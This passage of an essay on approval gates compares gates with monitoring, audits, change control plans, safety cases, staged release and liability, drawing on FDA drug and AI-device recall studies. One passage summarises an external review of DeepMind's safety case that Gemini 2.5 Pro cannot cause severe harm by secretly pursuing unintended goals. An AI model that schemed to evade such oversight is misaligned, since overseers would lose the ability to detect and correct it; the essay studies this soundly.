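Official review times can understate how long a gate holds up a project. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed one study through 14 US boards. The boards took an average of 14 days to approve it, but the local researchers had taken an average of 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the rules may explain the delay. A gate authority that wants to help small teams should therefore simplify its forms and answer questions early, as well as hire more reviewers.

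### Tiers, deadlines, reasons and appeals

Risk tiers reduce false refusals by keeping low-risk projects away from the full gate. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 low-risk projects are unacceptable. A gate with the error rates used above would stop 8 of those 10 but also refuse 99 acceptable projects, about 12 for every unacceptable one it stopped. A quick check makes more sense for these projects, and the UK already has a lighter "proportionate review" for less contentious research. But tiers also give developers an incentive to understate risk, as Boeing did with MCAS, which is another reason to have outsiders check the classifications.

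Time limits protect applicants from indefinite waits, but the rules must specify what happens when reviewers miss one. Automatic approval would reward applicants for submitting files too confusing to review in time, and automatic refusal would punish them for the gate authority's staff shortages. It would be better to pass the case to a reserve panel and publish the number of missed deadlines. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, recommends looking at the full distribution of review times, not only the average, because the distribution can show whether a board takes longer over complex studies. Speed is much easier to measure than the quality of decisions, but a board judged only on speed will tend to become fast and careless.

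Removing duplicate reviews would often save more time than setting a deadline. In the brain injury study, the median time to approval was 98 days in countries where one central approval covered every centre, and 189 days where other centres then had to repeat the full review. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, a 2026 survey, only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site. The disadvantage of a single review is that a mistaken approval would apply everywhere, so the review needs to be good.

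Publishing reasons helps later applicants and exposes inconsistent decisions. If the three committees that rejected opt-out consent had published their arguments, the next team could have changed its design or prepared a better defence, and the national authority could have issued guidance. In the herbal medicine exercise, it was unclear even from the committees' minutes why some had refused while others had asked for changes. A gate authority should publish its criteria and reasons but keep its test cases secret, because teams that knew the cases could tailor their work to pass them.

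An appeal can correct many false refusals. Suppose all 17 refused projects in the first example appeal to an independent body with the same error rates as the gate. The body would approve 8.1 of the 9 acceptable projects but also 1.6 of the 8 unacceptable ones. False refusals would fall from 9 to 0.9, and false clearances would rise from 2 to 3.6. The appeal would remove about five false refusals for each false clearance it added, the reverse of a second gate's effect. If a false clearance is less than five times as harmful as a false refusal, an easy appeal is a good idea. If it is much more harmful than that, the appeal body should require new evidence before it overturns a refusal.

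Job seekers or patients should also be able to challenge an approval, and the gate authority should have to reconsider it if they present evidence the reviewers did not have.

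## Gates compared with other methods of assurance

Appeals and second panels can correct some of a gate's mistakes, but their decisions also come before the system is widely used. Other methods collect evidence during use, organise evidence better or make the developer pay for harm. Medicine has the best records of what a gate misses.

### What approval leaves undiscovered in medicine

A new drug in the United States must pass a gate that requires trials on people. But most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a drug seriously injures 1 patient in 5,000, there is an 82% chance (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰) that no one in a trial of 1,000 people who take it will have that injury. A harm that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial.

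Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) studied the 222 new drugs and biologics that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They followed the drugs until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years, and found new safety problems with 71 of them (32%). The 123 problems led to 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first problem was 4.2 years. katheride reproduces the study's abstract in *Hot Topics*, a medical college library's blog.

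Most of the drugs stayed on sale with better warnings, so approving them may well have been right, and the 32% is not a rate of false clearance. The figure also leaves out any harm that nobody noticed or that the FDA didn't act on.

Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later problems. Hurried reviewers may have missed things, but difficult drugs also take longer to review. Drugs that were approved in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, which suggests easy cases explain part of the pattern.

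The gate for AI-enabled medical devices is less strict. Most of them reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device but not prospective testing on patients (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 separate events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events.

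Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% is a share of events, and some devices had many. About 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2% had one within five years.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch early. These companies may also sell more units, which would give more users the chance to find a fault. The study relied on public summaries of validation, left out software fixes that weren't labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

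A later study makes the link with validation look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903, up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, devices missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall rate, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

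### Monitoring, incident reports and audits

Monitoring means measuring a system's results while people use it and comparing them with set limits. It can reveal rare failures, gradual decline and the effects of real users, who are busier and less careful than testers. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device were among the problems most strongly associated with recalls. These problems are hard to find before deployment because they depend on the hospital as well as the software.

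Monitoring is limited to what someone can measure. For example, an employer can see how the people it hires perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. Monitoring also detects harm only after the harm has begun.

Incident reporting relies on users, staff and victims to notice a failure and report it. A central database can then connect cases that look like bad luck at each site. If 40 hospitals each see one strange result, none has much reason to suspect the software, but a regulator with all 40 reports does. Reports can also describe uses the developer never thought to measure.

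Many failures never produce a report. Ren and colleagues searched a collection of US adverse events and one of European safety notices, and found no matching report in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by name, so they may have missed some, and a manufacturer can find a fault itself. Still, a regulator that waited for reports would have had no warning about many of these devices. Calculating a failure rate from reports also requires knowing how often people used the system.

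An independent audit can find harm that nobody has complained about. An auditor could take 500 rejected benefit claims, have experienced caseworkers decide them again and count the mistakes. A gate can't do this, because the decisions don't exist yet. But an audit covers a sample from one period, so a fault that appears after the auditor leaves may last until the next audit. If the auditor has no power to stop the system, someone else must act on the findings.

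### Whether monitoring can replace a gate

Harrison.ai, which sells AI for reading medical scans, supported a petition that the FDA received in October 2025. The petition asked the agency to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions and rely on monitoring after release instead. The company, which already had eight clearances, argued that the American process was burdensome, poorly suited to fast-changing AI and an obstacle to useful products, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Review does delay products. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the median 510(k) review of an AI device authorised in 2024 took 151 days.

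On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a petition for 510(k) exemptions for radiology AI. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's reasons. The petition would have let each manufacturer assess its own risks and write its own monitoring plan, with no way for the FDA to evaluate the plan. It also depended on radiologists readily noticing when the software went wrong. But a doctor looking at a suspicious mammogram often can't tell whether the software is right without a biopsy, so a mistake may stay hidden until a patient has missed treatment or had an unnecessary operation.

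The FDA also argued that one clearance does not show that a company will develop its next device well. Over several years, it had put every application for one type of this software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the applicants had previous authorisations. This is good evidence that review finds faults in what applicants submit, but it doesn't show how many of the devices would have harmed patients. The FDA was defending its own procedure, but most of the more than 45 public comments also opposed the petition. The radiologists' society RSNA pointed out that the petition could have let entirely new products into clinics without review.

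Monitoring can replace much of a gate where users notice a mistake at once and can undo it, but it can't replace one where failures are hard to see or the first ones do lasting damage.

Projects that pass a strict gate still need monitoring. New drugs face one of the strictest gates in any industry, yet almost a third turned out to have a safety problem that required new action. A trial would have to give a drug to about 15,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of an injury that affects 1 patient in 5,000. Larger trials would find more such injuries, but patients would wait longer for every drug, including the safe ones. Even a larger trial can't test the effects of later changes, such as a new scanner that produces images unlike those in the test.

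### Approving later changes in advance

If every software update needed a new application, companies would postpone improvements, including safety fixes. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device, and the agency approves a range of later changes along with the first version. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for three parts:

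- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results each one must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If a change is in the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking again. If it fails the tests or isn't in the plan, a significant change will probably need a new application. A manufacturer that releases it anyway risks seizure of the product or a court order, according to the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance. That version recommends a small number of specific changes, and they must keep the device within its intended use. A company can't get approval for a tool that reads chest scans and later turn it into one that reads brain scans. (The EU's AI Act uses the same idea when it exempts changes that the original assessment planned for.)

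Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from chest scans, shows how such a plan works. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, or the first version's model if those details are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The second version identified 37 of the 83 and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, while the first identified 34 and cleared 188.

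The plan required evidence that neither measure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more. The share of cases detected rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so the update passed. The interval includes zero, so the result does not clearly show that the update was better. The 10-point margin is generous because the old version detected only 41% of cases, and an update that lost 9 points would detect over a fifth fewer. The plan limits such losses by also requiring each update to meet the original accuracy targets.

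Comparing updates with the originally authorised version, as in this study, stops small losses from adding up. But the manufacturer, whose staff helped to write the study, runs the tests. The FDA does not intend to re-review changes made under a plan, even when it later receives an application for something else. A regulator could spot-check updates on a secret set of scans, in case the company has gradually fitted its software to the same 300 patients.

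Few companies used these plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The plans suit a device that improves in foreseeable ways, but they are less useful for a general-purpose model, whose next version may have abilities that nobody can describe in advance.

### Safety cases as evidence for a gate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are facts that would make a step in the argument fail.

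A safety case can organise all the evidence for a gate. Suppose a department wants software to pick out benefit claims that need a closer look. The safety case's main claim might be that the software is safe enough to use in one region for six months, with a caseworker making every decision. The smaller claims could be that it flags disabled claimants no more often than their actual error rate justifies, that caseworkers correct most of its mistakes, and that nobody loses money during a check. The gate authority decides whether the evidence supports each claim, and can limit approval to that use.

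The argument also shows what to monitor afterwards. If it assumes that caseworkers spend ten minutes on each flagged claim and the logs show they spend 40 seconds, the argument has failed, even if no claimant has complained yet. This is harder to notice when the evidence file contains only test results, because nobody has written down which results depend on which assumptions.

The danger with a safety case is that a developer can write a persuasive one for itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders, each working about a day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled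 humans to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

The reviewers praised the argument's clarity but disputed its claim about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and ordinary checks failed, but nobody was hiding anything. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example alone supports their point.

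They also found that the company had not defined "severe harm" or said how widely its staff would use the model inside Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They couldn't tell whether the safety case had affected the decision to release the model. A safety case reports on a model's safety, but it can't block a release unless a gate depends on it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that the documents may become detached from the understanding that decision-makers need. An executive can sign a 200-page argument without being able to say which step is weakest, so a gate authority could ask the executive to identify that step before it accepts the signature.

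### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small group and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This produces evidence from real use while limiting the number of people exposed.

In a staged release, the size of each stage determines which faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault harms 1 user in 10,000, a stage with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it. With 30,000 users the chance is 95%, and the fault would harm about 3 of them on average. Releasing the same system to 10 million people at once would harm about 1,000. The stages therefore prevent nearly all the harm, provided somebody notices the early cases and stops the expansion.

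A staged release can miss harms that are slow to appear. A one-month stage would have missed most of the drug problems, which took years to emerge. Early users may also be unrepresentative. Volunteers who like new technology tend to forgive its mistakes and know how to work around them, while the people most at risk may join only at the last stage. And some harms don't grow with the number of users, since one criminal with early access can be enough to cause them.

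When a release moves from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone, each expansion should be a gate with its own pass conditions, because without them the schedule only slows the launch.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to use what it knows about its own product, including things no regulator thought to ask about. Insurance adds a second party with money at stake. An insurer can compare claims across many companies, charge more for risky practices and refuse to cover a firm that skips basic tests. Gate reviewers, by contrast, assess one project at a time and seldom learn the consequences of their mistakes.

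Courts can act only if a victim knows about the harm, can prove its cause and can afford to sue. A job applicant rejected by an unfair tool usually doesn't know the tool was unfair. A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $500 million sells a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $5 million. If it considers only its own money, it will refuse to spend $6 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk.

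Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, but insurers set prices from past claims. A new kind of disaster has no past claims, so they may refuse to cover it or set a low limit on what they will pay. Money is also a limited remedy, because it can replace lost wages fairly well but can't bring back someone who has died.

### Three cases

These differences can be put into a rough formula. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious fault and *d* the chance that the gate finds it before release. Let *H* be the harm the fault would do before someone stopped the system, and *r* the share of that harm that can be undone or compensated. Then

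expected benefit of the gate = *p* × *d* × *H* × (1 − *r*).

The gate is worth having if this exceeds its cost, including delay and false refusals. The figures in the table are invented, and any money value for deaths or lost rights is disputable, but the figures show how much the cases differ.

| System | *p* | *d* | *H* | *r* | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tool that summarises meetings | 10% | 50% | $20,000 | 90% | $100 |
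| System that decides benefit claims | 10% | 50% | $20 million | 50% | $500,000 |
| Technology whose first failure could be irreversible | 1% | 10% | $10 billion | 0% | $10 million |

An office tool that summarizes meetings doesn't need a full review costing $10,000, because staff who attended will spot most errors and can correct them. A short privacy check, a button for reporting mistakes and an easy way to switch the tool off are enough. If the company starts using the summaries to judge its employees, the harm is no longer small or easy to reverse, and the project needs a proper gate.

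Back payments can repair part of the harm caused by a faulty benefits system, but they can't undo an eviction. Some faults are visible before launch. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and claimed debts from many who owed nothing. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. A gate with the power to refuse could have stopped the scheme before it launched. Complaints began soon after the scheme expanded, but the people who received them let it run for years. The government later repaid more than A$700 million.

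Other faults appear only in use, for example when claimants start describing their circumstances differently because they have heard what the software looks for. If the gate has a 5% chance of finding such a fault instead of 50%, its expected benefit drops to $50,000, and the department may do better to spend the money on monitoring. Fast monitoring also makes the gate less valuable. If monitoring stops the fault after one month instead of twelve, *H* falls to about $1.7 million, and the benefit of a gate with a 50% chance of finding the fault falls to about $42,000. The two methods are therefore partly substitutes for harms that can be repaired.

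A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, for instance to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. Once the modified insects are breeding in the wild, it may be impossible to remove them. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model creates the same problem, because people will copy them. With irreversible technologies like these, monitoring barely reduces *H*, since the first failure may do most of the damage. Staged release helps only while the stages are contained, as in sealed cages. Liability fails because the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

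The gate is therefore valuable even if it finds only one fault in ten, but reviewers also know least in this case, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. If the tests could not reveal the fault at all, *d* would be zero and the gate would only cause delay. The gate authority should then refuse release until someone develops a better test or a way to reverse the failure. Refusal also harms people, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands a year, so the authority should compare the risk of release with the risks of bed nets, drugs and other methods that can be stopped.

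### Combining the methods and withdrawing approval

For the benefits system, a sensible sequence would start with a safety case, which outsiders examine at the gate authority's request. The authority then approves a pilot in shadow mode and, if the results are good enough, live use in one region and later in others. The department monitors the assumptions in the safety case, claimants can report mistakes, and an auditor re-decides a sample of claims each year. The department pays for wrongful decisions out of the budget of the office that wanted the software. A change plan covers routine updates.

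All this is of little use unless someone can withdraw approval. The staff who run a system usually see a failure first, but they may have the most to lose by admitting it. An outside regulator is freer to act but hears about the problem later. A duty manager, the gate authority and the regulator should therefore each be able to stop the system alone, and a breach of certain limits should stop it automatically. Only the gate authority should be able to restart it, and only after seeing new evidence. The regulator should be able to overrule the authority if it acts too slowly.

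Suspension also has to be practical. If the department has dismissed its caseworkers, switching off the software will stop people's payments, so the gate authority should require a working fallback before launch and a rehearsal of switching to it.

Recalling a product that customers already have can take a long time. When Lee and colleagues finished their count, 108 of the 182 recall events were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. An open recall doesn't mean that every faulty device is still in use.

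Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse if the manufacturer doesn't supply confirming data. This shifts the burden of proof to the manufacturer, so the regulator no longer has to build a case for withdrawal. Accelerated approval for US cancer drugs is a partial precedent. It lets a drug onto the market on early evidence while the company gathers more. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 drugs that received it from 2011 to 2020. By the time of the study, 33 had moved to full approval, 11 had left the market and 8 still had accelerated approval. Only 2 left for safety reasons, so this route also removes products whose benefits nobody could confirm. An AI approval with an expiry date could do the same, though the regulator would need to protect patients or claimants who had come to depend on the system.
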